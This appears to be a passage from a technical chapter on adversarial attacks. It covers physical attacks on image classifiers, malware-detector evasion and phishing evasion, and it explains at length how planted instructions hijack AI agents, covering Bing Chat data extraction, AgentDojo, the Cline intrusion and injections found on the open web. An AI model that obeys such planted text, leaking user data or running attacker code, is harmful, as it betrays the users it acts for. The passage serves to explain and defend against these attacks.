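Each *v* is a view, a function that turns the object into the picture the classifier receives. As before, *t* is the target label, and *d* measures the visible difference between the altered and unaltered pictures. There are infinitely many views, so at each step the attacker draws some at random, computes the gradient for each, and changes the pattern in the direction that helps most on average. A pattern that works only from the front helps little on average, because few of the random views are from the front.

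For a solid object, *x* is the colour pattern on its surface, and *v* renders the object in a random pose. For a given pose, each pixel of the image is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a background, so the attacker can backpropagate from the image to the surface colours. Athalye and colleagues averaged across 40 poses at a time. For objects they meant to print, they also simulated camera noise, lighting changes and printer colour errors.

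The researchers attacked Inception v3, the Google classifier that Carlini and Wagner had used, with full access to its parameters. On 1,000 2D images, each in 1,000 random simulated views, the classifier gave the attackers' randomly chosen label 96.4% of the time. For simulated 3D objects, the average was 83.4%, and some results were much lower. The researchers then 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs, gave another wrong label in 16%, and labelled it correctly in 2%. For the baseball, the figures were 59%, 31% and 10%.

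Athalye and colleagues found that an attacker generally needs a larger change to fool a classifier across a wider range of views. A physical change must also be large enough for the camera to register, so attackers outside the laboratory often try to make the change look innocent rather than invisible.

### Stop signs and cars on the market

The best-known physical attack made a classifier read a real stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign, using only black and white stickers. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed the stickers to resemble graffiti, which drivers see often and ignore. They computed them in three steps:

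1. They photographed the sign at various distances and angles and in different light, and added artificial variations in brightness and cropping.
2. They optimised a change to the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrates the change in a few places. This showed where the classifier was most sensitive.
3. They restricted the change to sticker-shaped areas in those places and optimised again over all the pictures, with a further penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce.

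The researchers photographed the altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. The classifier labeled it "Speed Limit 45" every time. They then filmed the sign with a phone from a car moving at up to 20 mph and tested every tenth frame. The attack succeeded on 84.8% of them. Stickers computed to make a second classifier output a different speed limit worked from 80% of the positions and on 87.5% of the frames.

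We can infer little about cars from these figures, because Eykholt and colleagues had built both classifiers and knew their parameters. They also cropped each picture to the sign by hand, whereas a car needs an object detector to find the sign first. When they cropped the pictures semi-randomly, keeping most of the sign in view, the targeted success rate fell to 70% on one classifier and 60% on the other. The classifiers still gave a wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively, and a car that misses a stop sign is dangerous whichever wrong label it assigns.

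Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested such attacks on four commercial cars, all 2023 and 2024 models from leading brands in the US. They tried to keep the cars from detecting stop signs and 25 mph signs. They didn't know the cars' internal models, so they designed stickers using two freely available object detectors as surrogates and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They used three published methods, including that of Eykholt and colleagues. Not every car recognised both kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations of method, surrogate, car and sign.

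Of these, 28 had no effect. The other two worked against the same car's stop-sign recognition in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original researchers tested transfer between academic models. Those earlier figures were also a poor guide to which method would work. The method with the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, failed in all ten of its combinations, although its inventors had used it successfully on another commercial car. The method of Eykholt and colleagues had the lowest reported rate, 18.9%, but produced one of the two successes.

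Wang and colleagues ran small tests, with three runs per combination, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They rebuilt all three attacks because none of the inventors had released the code, though the rebuilt versions performed about as well as the originals or better on academic models.

While looking for an explanation, the researchers discovered that many cars keep a detected sign in memory until they pass its position. The researchers held up a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within three seconds.

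This makes signs harder to hide and false signs easier to plant. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could register the sign, while a false sign needs to be registered only once. Suppose there are *n* such moments and the attack works at each with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of hiding the sign is *p*ⁿ, and the chance of planting a false one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 84.8%, the attack's success rate per frame in the drive-by test, and *n* is 10, the sign stays hidden only 19% of the time. A false sign that works at each moment with a probability of only 15% is registered 80% of the time. Neighbouring frames are not independent, so these numbers only illustrate the effect. Wang and colleagues recalculated published results with memory taken into account, and some hiding attacks with reported success rates of 50%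 to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

However, sign memory alone doesn't explain the road-test results. The stickers fooled only one car, which has sign memory, and every attack failed on the one car without it. Many of the attacks probably failed because they transferred poorly from the surrogate models to the cars' own models.

### Stripes, heat and scratches

Some physical attacks need no optimisation because they exploit how a sensor measures the world. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, September 2026) reports that plain stripes or checkerboards can make a vehicle misjudge the distance to an obstacle. The research, led by Sara Rampazzi with two Japanese universities, concerns stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing images from two side-by-side cameras.

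A nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one. For each point *x* in the left picture, the software tries various shifts *d* and picks the one at which the two pictures agree best, which is the one with the lowest matching cost *C*(*x*, *d*). *DepthVanish* (2025) describes how a pattern that repeats every *s* pixels disturbs this. Since *C*(*x*, *d*) ≈ *C*(*x*, *d* + *ns*) for every whole number *n*, several shifts match almost equally well.

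Suppose an object 14 metres away shifts by 20 pixels and has stripes 8 pixels apart. Shifts of 12 and 28 pixels then match about as well as the true one. Distance is inversely proportional to the shift, so the software may place the object 23 or 10 metres away.

In one of the Florida tests, researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system estimated that part of that vehicle was closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The same weakness appeared across several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. A striped fence can have the same effect without an attacker, so Rampazzi treats the weakness as a safety problem as well as a security one.

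The University of Florida announcement gives no success rates, and earlier work suggests that placement and design matter. *DepthVanish* reports that when a pattern was simply repeated inside a patch, the system estimated 7.1 metres for an object 7 metres away. The patch had an effect only after the spacing within it was optimised. The Florida group reports that a small pattern can work in the right place, but someone with a can of paint couldn't count on finding that place.

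For conventional algorithms, Rampazzi's group changed the software to recognise repeated patterns and stop the system from choosing a wrong distance. They also modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. They preferred this to training on more striped examples because the fault lies in the matching problem that the AI models inherited.

Several other recent attacks on cameras are equally simple. In March 2026 the same group showed that heat sources in the surroundings can make thermal cameras miss real obstacles or detect ones that don't exist, according to the University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked* (2026). *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which scratches on the camera lens shift the estimated depth. *Ghost Attack* (2026) used a nineteenth-century optical illusion against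 face recognition. The illusion works without access to the model or to the person the attacker wants to imitate, whereas earlier attacks that projected computed patterns onto people's faces required both.

### Malware has to keep working

Changing a program's bytes may make it crash, whereas changing an image's pixels still leaves a valid image. Many malware detectors also classify features extracted from a file, such as the functions it calls or the text it contains, rather than the bytes themselves. An attacker with the gradient may learn that removing a certain function call would lower the detector's score, but the malware may need that function.

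*Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) states that the attacker can use gradients on such features provided that a real file with the altered features can be built. Security researchers call the set of possible real files the "problem space", as distinct from the feature space. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies of network-security classifiers in which methods from image recognition produced examples that no real traffic could match.

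Adding material is usually safer than removing it. In 2019 Skylight, an Australian security firm, used this approach to build a universal bypass of the antivirus product made by Cylance, a BlackBerry subsidiary. According to Skylight's own account in the AI Incident Database, its researchers found that the product's model relied heavily on strings, the pieces of readable text in a file, and had a strong bias in favour of one video game. They copied a list of strings from the game and appended it to malicious files, which then passed as harmless.

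The method repeats the "good words" attack used on spam filters fifteen years earlier. It is also a kind of universal perturbation, because the same strings worked on many files. Tom's Hardware's *BlackBerry's Cylance AI Antivirus Defeated by Embarrassing Universal Bypass* reports that it worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on 90% of a larger set of 384. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, said it worked on about 85% of the files tested, while Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. CERT/CC noted that the attack would take little effort at either rate, since an unskilled attacker could append the strings without rewriting the malware. According to SecurityWeek, BlackBerry Cylance prepared an update and played down the impact.

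Skylight found the bypass by studying the product carefully, without needing a gradient. The attack appears not to have gone beyond a demonstration. Vassilev and colleagues list the Cylance case with other research attacks, including evasion of a Palo Alto Networks detector for malware's control traffic, and state that none of them led to attacks by criminals.

### The file-type classifier in Gmail

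Gmail's malware defences were vulnerable to a gradient attack through the component that identifies file types. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., 2025) describes how Gmail checks attachments in three stages. A fast scanner first looks for the signatures of known malware. A routing stage then identifies the file's type, partly with a neural network called Magika, and sends the file to a slower scanner that specialises in that type.

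If Magika misclassifies a PDF, the file can go to a scanner that isn't designed for PDFs, so the attacker doesn't have to defeat the best PDF scanner. Google had published Magika as open-source software with the same parameters that Gmail used, so anyone could compute its gradients. The researchers, most of them at Google or Google DeepMind, worked with Gmail's permission and sent malware only to accounts they controlled.

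Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. A byte has 256 possible values and can't change by a fraction, so PGD doesn't apply directly. Nasr and colleagues adapted a method from attacks on language models. They used the gradient to find the most influential bytes, tried replacement values, and kept the one that worked best. They repeated this until Magika gave the wrong file type.

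At first they ignored whether the altered file would still open. On 1,130 files of 113 types, changing five bytes was enough to fool Magika 90% of the time. They then changed only what they call blind spots, places where a change doesn't affect how the file works, such as comments in PDF and JavaScript files, file names inside ZIP archives and text fields in PNG images. Under this restriction they tested seven common formats and had to change 13 bytes to reach 90%. With more changes, they succeeded on every file.

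The 90% figure is the rate at which Magika misidentified files, and getting malware through Gmail as a whole was harder. Gmail also uses file extensions. It blocks .exe files immediately and seems to send .pdf files to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. For the full test, the researchers chose one malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs already missed, altered it to fool Magika and an older file-type tool, and removed the extension. Gmail delivered the file, which still opened as a PDF on Ubuntu, but on some other systems the attacker might have to persuade the victim to restore the extension. This single case shows that the attack is possible but doesn't give a success rate for Gmail as a whole.

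The byte counts also mean something different from the budget ε for images. Nobody judges whether a file's bytes look natural, and a program with 1,000 altered bytes is still malware if it does the same damage. Nasr and colleagues count bytes to measure how fragile the model is, and they concede that a determined attacker could change more.

To fix this, the researchers looked for a private version of Magika that an attacker couldn't imitate with the public one. Retraining the same network from a different random start lowered the attack's success rate with 10-byte changes from 90% to 35%. An attacker who trained several surrogate models and attacked them all at once raised the rate most of the way back to 90%. Changing which parts of the file the model reads had a similar result, though the attacker needed more surrogates. Adversarial training lowered accuracy too much. A model trained against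 15-byte changes correctly identified fewer than 90% of ordinary files, compared with 99% before.

Their chosen method scrambles the 1,536 bytes in blocks of 16 before the network reads them, using a secret key and one round of AES, a standard cipher. One round leaves enough of the pattern for the network to learn from. An attacker without the key can only train surrogates on differently scrambled bytes, so the surrogates' gradients are a poor guide to the real model. The researchers simulated a well-resourced attacker with 512 surrogates, who needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file.

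Google has deployed this defence in Gmail. It removes the advantage that the public version gave attackers, but doesn't make the network itself robust. Someone who obtained the key and parameters could attack it as before, and someone who can send enough test files could search for an attack without gradients. Fifty bytes is also a small number, since most common formats have room for more than 1,000 free bytes near the start of the file.

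### Evidence from phishing and identity fraud

Nasr and colleagues note that there are very few known cases of criminals using gradients to do specific harm to a deployed system. There is much better evidence that criminals evade classifiers by other means. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues brought together researchers and people from industry to study how attackers behave. One of their cases is a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate the login page of a bank or other company to steal passwords. The detector combines several models that judge a page's appearance, and passes uncertain results to human analysts.

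Vassilev and colleagues report that the study examined 4,600 pages the image classifier had marked uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples among them, about 2%. The phishers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the images. None of these techniques requires access to the model, and a phisher can learn which ones work by trial and error.

The sample contains only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would miss a well-optimised attack, which would make the detector confident that the page was harmless. Biggio's group showed this effect with other detectors in 2013. The study is therefore good evidence that phishers use simple tricks, but weaker evidence that none of them uses anything better.

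Phishers who fool the detector must still fool a person. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested whether adversarial pages do so in a study of 470 people. Half judged legitimate pages mixed with ordinary phishing pages. The other half judged legitimate pages mixed with adversarial phishing pages, which the researchers had either made to evade their own detector or taken from the 100 real cases. Three of the researchers' four alterations, such as a new background image, deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing did. People spotted pages with the fourth, added typing errors, more often.

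People spotted the real phishers' adversarial pages more easily than ordinary phishing pages. This suggests that crude evasion loses phishers some victims, although the participants knew they were looking for phishing and were probably more alert than most victims. Phishers may still find it worthwhile, because a blocked page deceives nobody. Yuan and colleagues also mention that one security company's detector missed more than 9,000 phishing pages in a single month, some with alterations that most people would notice. When so many pages get through, phishers have little reason to learn optimisation.

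The largest number of attacks in this section comes from identity fraud. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, an online identity-checking company, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification in the second half of 2020. Several US states used the service for unemployment claims, and the fraudsters wanted pandemic relief benefits. They wore masks, used deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos made with AI), or held up pictures and videos of other people. In a separate case, US prosecutors said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me's face recognition, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

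The 80,000 figure counts attempts and doesn't show how many succeeded. Whether they count as adversarial examples depends on how broadly one uses the term. Vassilev and colleagues include them under evasion attacks, and a person in a mask has deliberately altered the camera's input to get a wrong answer. But a photograph of somebody else isn't a small change to the fraudster's own face. If a face-recognition model matches the photograph to the person it shows, the model has worked correctly, and the failure is in the separate check that a live person is in front of the camera.

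Network intrusion detectors are hard to attack for a different reason. They monitor traffic inside an organisation, and outsiders usually can't query them or see their parameters. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that research on evading these detectors has paid too little attention to practical limits, and that attacks are least practical against models that change over time. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, still call white-box access to such systems highly unrealistic, and cite no case of a real attacker using gradients to evade one. Their own tests assume this access only as a worst case, and let the simulated attacker alter the model's input features directly, without requiring that any traffic could produce them.

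### Why optimised attacks are rare, and whether that will last

The usual explanation is that attackers want money or access, and computing an adversarial example is rarely the easiest way to get either. Nasr and colleagues list alternatives for images, such as changing the contrast or trying random pictures until the model makes a mistake. Malware authors can encrypt or repack their programs, and a phisher can blur a logo in seconds. A gradient attack needs a copy of the model or a good surrogate, some knowledge of machine learning, and a way to turn the result into a working file or object. In the tests on commercial cars, even specialists often failed at the last two steps.

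This explanation fits the evidence well, but it depends on how much effort each kind of attack takes, which can change. In the Gmail study, the best counterexample, the routine way to evade detection was laborious obfuscation, while the gradient attack used published methods on a published model and changed 13 bytes. As companies add machine-learning components to their security products, and base some of them on open models, more systems may have a similar weak point. Better defences could also push attackers towards adversarial examples. If phishing detectors learned to catch every blurred logo, attackers would have more reason to look for changes that fool the detector but look normal to the victim.

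*Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* points out that attackers can automate the optimisation behind adversarial examples and produce them on a large scale. One skilled person could therefore write a tool that many unskilled criminals use, as already happens with other kinds of malware.

It is also unclear how much the absence of known cases proves. A defender can recognise a mask or a blurred logo by looking at it. Thirteen odd bytes in the comments of a PDF are much harder to notice, and a successful attack raises no alarm that would prompt anyone to look. Known cases probably underrepresent optimised attacks, though nobody has measured by how much.

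New tools may help attackers who use simple methods just as much. SpecterOps' *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* (June 2026) describes how the security firm used a language model to study how the rules and models work in a commercial product that detects attacks on computers. Skylight's researchers found the Cylance bypass by that sort of analysis, and a criminal who could automate it might find similar shortcuts without computing a gradient.

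## How instructions hidden in data take over an agent

A phisher who blurs a bank's logo must fool a classifier and then a person. An attack on an agent can skip the person, because the model's output is a request for an action. Text that changes the output can make the agent send an email or move money. The attacker doesn't need the model's gradients, and often needs to know little about the target except that it reads its user's mail.

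### One email's path through the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise their unread mail. The agent has one tool that reads the inbox and another that adds entries to the user's calendar. One of the three unread messages is from a stranger. In the last paragraph, the stranger asks any AI assistant handling the message to add a calendar entry reminding the user to buy oranges.

1. The software assembles the first prompt from the developer's system prompt, descriptions of the two tools and the user's request.
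2. The model outputs a request to read the inbox. The software runs it and gets the three messages back as text.
3. The software appends this text to the sequence, with markers that label it as the output of a tool, and runs the model again. The stranger's paragraph is now in the same token sequence as the user's request.
4. After three ordinary emails, the model would put nearly all the probability for the next token on the opening words of a summary. The stranger's paragraph moves some of it to the tokens that open a calendar request. If the software picks one of those, the model goes on to fill in the date and the oranges.
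5. The software recognises a valid tool request and executes it with the user's permissions.
6. The software adds the calendar's confirmation to the sequence and runs the model once more. The model writes the summary, which may not mention the calendar at all.

Through step 3, the paragraph is data, which programs store, fetch and copy like any other text. In step 4 it begins to act as a command, because it changes which request the model outputs. In step 5, software carries out that request. The mail server, the calendar and the loop have all worked as designed. The software in step 5 can't detect where the request came from, because a request for a reminder the user wanted would look exactly the same.

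### From a translation trick to Bing Chat

The attack got its name before agents were common. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, was supposed to translate a text into French. The text contained a sentence telling the model to disregard the task and write something else, and GPT-3 did so. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). These were direct injections, since the attacker was the person typing.

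Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. An attacker can put instructions on a web page and wait for a search to retrieve them, or email them to the victim. The researchers tested the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, and on mock applications they built around OpenAI's models, with tools for searching, email and storing notes.

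In one demonstration, researchers tried to leak a user's data through Bing Chat, which could read the open page from a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. They hid instructions in a part of the page's code that the browser doesn't display, telling the chatbot to find out the user's real name. A researcher playing a journalist asked about the weather. Bing Chat answered, then turned the conversation to the user's work. Once it had a name, it pressed the user to open a link containing a code made from that name. The hidden text had told it to be persuasive without raising suspicion, but hadn't suggested how. An attacker may therefore need to supply only the goal, which is one reason the attack takes so little skill.

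In other demonstrations, the model took actions the user had not asked for. In the mock email program, a planted message got the model to forward that message to the people in the address book, the worm-like attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe. In another mock application, the model copied part of the planted text into its long-term notes. The researchers reset the application, and it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the last conversation. The model then read the notes and was compromised again.

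Planted text can also deny service, by giving the model a long task or by corrupting its search queries so that its answers are useless. Greshake and colleagues considered the corrupted queries more dangerous, because users are less likely to notice them.

The demonstrations showed that these harms were possible, but not how often an attempt would succeed. The mock tools returned prepared content and could not reach real systems. In a test on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, the attack worked in small examples but much less well when the researchers put the planted text in a larger program.

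### Why plain language is enough

The panda's pattern had to come from a gradient because nobody had trained GoogLeNet to respond to faint noise. Developers do train language models to follow written instructions. The stranger's paragraph makes use of that training, so a plainly worded request can do what an image attack needs thousands of computed changes to achieve. (Attackers can also optimise injected text, or hide it in an image, but they don't have to.)

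The labelling in step 3 should stop the model from following hidden instructions. Agent software places special tokens, called role tags, around each piece of text to show whether it came from the developer, the user, the model or a tool. Developers train models to give a user's text authority and to treat a tool's text only as information. The software inserts the tags, so someone writing an email has no control over them. If models went by the tags, they would not act on the request for a calendar entry.

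Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much models rely on role tags. They took passages of ordinary web text, wrapped each passage in five different tags in turn, and recorded the model's internal activations. They then used these activations to train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates which role the model is assigning to a token. The wording was identical under every tag, so the probe could learn only the effect of the tag.

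The researchers then took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' messages as tool output, which reproduces the situation of the planted email. On the four models tested, the probes still gave "user" an average probability of 76% to 88%, and "tool" never more than 20%. The way the text was written therefore had far more effect than the tag, though the tag had some. On one model, the "user" score fell from 99.7% under the correct tag to 87.6% under the wrong one.

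The score also predicted what agents did. Ye and colleagues embedded the same command, to upload a secret file, in web pages that an agent had been asked to summarise. They varied only the framing around the command, using 212 versions, some of which simply claimed the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2% of the time in the group with the lowest "user" scores and 70% in the group with the highest.

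This correlation could have another cause, since a framing that claims the user's authority might persuade the model for reasons unrelated to roles. But the score still predicted success among framings that made the same claim. A related test gives better evidence of cause. The researchers added text imitating the model's private reasoning to harmful requests in a chat, and this succeeded 61% of the time. When they reworded the text to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style, success fell to 10%. Absurd arguments worked nearly as well as plausible ones, at 60% against 63%, so the argument's plausibility hardly mattered.

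Ye and colleagues conclude that when a model ignores an injected command, it has usually recognised a familiar attack rather than identified where the text came from. Their probes covered only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may distinguish roles better. If the conclusion holds for those too, a model's success against known attacks is a poor predictor of how it will respond to newly worded ones.

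### SQL injection and the confused deputy

Databases had a similar problem, and developers found a reliable fix for it. Suppose a shop's website builds each database command by pasting the customer's search term into a template. A customer who types the right punctuation can end the search term early, and the database treats the rest of the text as further commands. With a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the search term separately. The text that fills the blank can't change the structure of the command, so the database treats whatever the customer types as a search term.

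A database engine handles commands differently from values, but language models have no equivalent separation. Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, within days of naming the attack, that he knew how to beat SQL injection but not prompt injection. David C, a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency, made the fuller argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. He considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar cure. A model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, so a developer who leaves a blank in a prompt can't stop whatever fills it from affecting the prediction.

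This is correct about the architecture, though experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that role tags do leave some trace inside the model, which better training might strengthen. Even then, the model would only tend to keep instructions and data separate, while a parameterised query guarantees that separation.

Agents also have to act on data to be useful. An agent asked to pay the bill in an attached file must take the amount and account number from a document somebody else wrote. Coding agents look for guidance from a project's maintainers in a file named AGENTS.md. *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that agents ran malware because of instructions in such a file. An agent that let no document influence its actions couldn't pay the bill, whereas a shop's database never needs to let a search term change what it does.

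David C prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, security engineers' term for a program that has more authority than the person making a request and can be tricked into using it for that person. For example, if a printing service is allowed to read every file on a server and prints whatever file name it receives, an employee can use it to read documents they aren't allowed to open. The programmer can fix this by making the service check the employee's own permissions first.

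In the inbox example, the stranger has no access to the calendar and the agent does. The comparison explains why the damage depends more on the agent's permissions than on the attacker's skill, since the same email does nothing if the agent can only read. It is less useful for finding a fix, because the printing service can identify who made a request, while the agent's software receives only the model's request, which may have come from the user's words, the stranger's or a mixture. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable", and recommends reducing the risk and limiting what a deceived model can do. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, similarly writes for Google that this isn't a problem developers solve once and leave behind.

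David C also draws a warning from the history of SQL injection. The attack dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, by which time most websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Safer defaults made it rare only after a decade of breaches. He argues that companies now adding language models to their applications are similarly ignorant of the risk, and that this time there may be no complete fix.

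### How AgentDojo tests an agent

Measuring the risk requires attacking an agent while it does real work. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *AgentDojo*, a test environment for this purpose. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank, all filled with invented emails, appointments and transactions, and gives the agent tools to read and change this data.

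A user task is an ordinary request, such as counting the day's appointments. An injection task is something the attacker wants the agent to do, such as sending a security code from the user's mail to the attacker's address. The researchers put the injected instruction in placeholders where outsiders could realistically add text, such as the body of an email. They pair every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The workspace environment has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which gives 240 pairs. The four environments together have 97 user tasks, 27 injection tasks and 629 pairs.

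After each run, a short program compares the data before and after. In the example of the oranges, it would check the summary for the user's task and look in the calendar for the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge, because an injection good enough to take over the agent might take over the judge as well. They report three scores:

| Score | What it counts | Out of |
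|---|---|---|
| Benign utility | User tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks | 97 user tasks |
| Utility under attack | Pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects | 629 pairs |
| Targeted attack success rate | Pairs in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal | 629 pairs |

The attack success rate should be read together with the other two measures. An agent that refuses to use any tool has an attack success rate of zero, but it cannot complete tasks that require tools. An injection can also disrupt the user's task without achieving the attacker's goal, which lowers utility under attack and amounts to a denial of service.

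An incompetent agent can look secure because it fails to carry out the attacker's task even after the injection has taken hold. This happened often with weaker models in 2024, which is partly why more capable ones tended to be easier to attack. AgentDojo can check for this by giving the agent each injection task as an open request from the user, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains. If the agent fails then, its failure under attack isn't evidence that it resists injection. According to the same paper, AgentDojo now has more than 900 pairs of user and injection tasks.

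An attack counts as successful only if the agent completes the whole injected task. One task told the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. GPT-4o never did both, so the success rate was 0%, but it often did one of the two, which a real victim would not consider a failed attack.

Debenedetti and colleagues also tested how much the attacker needs to know. Their injected text succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of pairs when it correctly named the model and the user, 45.8% when it used neutral wording, and about 23% when it guessed the names wrong. An attacker who knows neither name can therefore use neutral wording and succeed almost as often. The share of the text that the attacker controls seems to matter more. In the Slack environment, where planted web pages made up much of what the agent read, the attack succeeded 92% of the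 time.

These figures are for a 2024 model and a fixed set of injected texts. The researchers meant AgentDojo to be a framework that others would extend with new attacks, since a defence can easily stop one wording of an attack and fail against another.

### The Cline intrusion

The best-documented real incident began with a public bug report. Cline is an open-source coding assistant with several million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to read and sort issues filed on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and the agent could run shell commands on its host machine.

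Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that the issue's title went directly into the agent's prompt. An attacker could use the title to tell the agent that it had to install a certain software package before continuing, and the package would run the attacker's code. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) reports that Claude complied every time he tested this on a copy of the repository. The role tags did not help because the software had pasted the stranger's words into the same message as the maintainers' instructions, much as a poorly written website pastes a search term into a database command.

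The agent could read the code on GitHub and edit issues, but it could not publish anything. However, it shared a storage area, the cache, with the job that publishes Cline's nightly releases. According to Khan, an attacker running code through the agent could fill the cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk, which makes GitHub delete the older entries, and then put altered files in their place. The nightly job would load those files and expose the credentials it uses to publish releases.

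Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and got no answer to several messages. He published his findings on 9 February, and the maintainers removed the agent within about half an hour. They also started replacing the credentials, but Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says they deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry programmers use to install JavaScript software, and left the exposed one active. On 17 February somebody used the exposed token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. It stayed up for about eight hours, and anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent they hadn't asked for.

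Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traced the intrusion to an earlier date. He recovered a deleted issue from an archive of GitHub activity, and its title contained an injected instruction. An account imitating the name of a GitHub service had opened the issue on 28 January, twelve days before Khan's article, and closed it within about five minutes. Khan's test copy had been public, and the title closely followed his tests. On 27 January, the same account had tried to attack another company's test repository by hiding a command in a branch name, an older technique that doesn't involve AI.

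It is not certain that the token leaked this way. Khan saw signs of a poisoned cache in the nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February. He called the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but said he couldn't confirm it. Cline's account describes the same chain as the cause of the exposure, but doesn't identify who used it. The recovered issue makes this explanation much stronger because it shows that an outsider tried the attack on the real project a few days before those signs appeared.

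The motive is also unclear. Bargury thinks the account belonged to a bug hunter, someone who looks for flaws in hope of a reward, because the added program was harmless and the other target had invited such tests. Even so, this was an unauthorised intrusion that reached other people's computers. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats the blog grith.ai's estimate of about 4,000 downloads, though one machine can account for several. Whoever held the token could have published malware to the same people. Cline concluded that giving such an agent a shell is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

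### Other demonstrations

Most of the dramatic examples still come from researchers. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration by Nassi and colleagues in which an emailed invitation let an attacker locate the recipient, extract data and turn on a boiler. Constantin reports in *AI agent security* (2026) that four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July 2026. The targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and the memory that agents keep between sessions. Greshake and colleagues had attacked such memory in a mock application three years earlier.

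### Planted instructions on the open web

Two large studies have searched for injections that people put on web pages for their own purposes. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages, about one page in 100,000. Most came from a few templates copied from site to site. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in the code, and many of the rest were hidden by visual tricks.

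Many of these instructions had little to do with theft. People used them to protect a site's content from AI crawlers, expose bots, promote somebody's reputation, or target the software that companies use to screen job applicants. A site owner who plants text to keep a crawler away uses the same mechanism as a thief, but is arguably defending their own property.

Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 experiments on 13 models to test whether they would follow injected instructions. The highest rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. Models followed the instructions less often when the software preserved the page's structure. Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a sentence came from a hidden comment, so the agent's own software can make an injection more convincing. A low rate is less reassuring for a web page than for a targeted email, because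 every agent that visits the page receives the same text. If 1,000 agents read a page and 2% follow its instructions, a single injection reaches 20 users.

Google published the results of a similar search in April 2026, using a public archive that copies two to three billion pages a month. Its researchers searched for typical phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether the text was out of place, and checked the results by hand. The phrase search mostly found articles about prompt injection. Among the real attempts were pranks, requests to recommend a business, and a trap that sent AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A small number tried to steal data, and several told the agent to delete the user's files, but these looked like experiments by individual site owners and were unlikely to work. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

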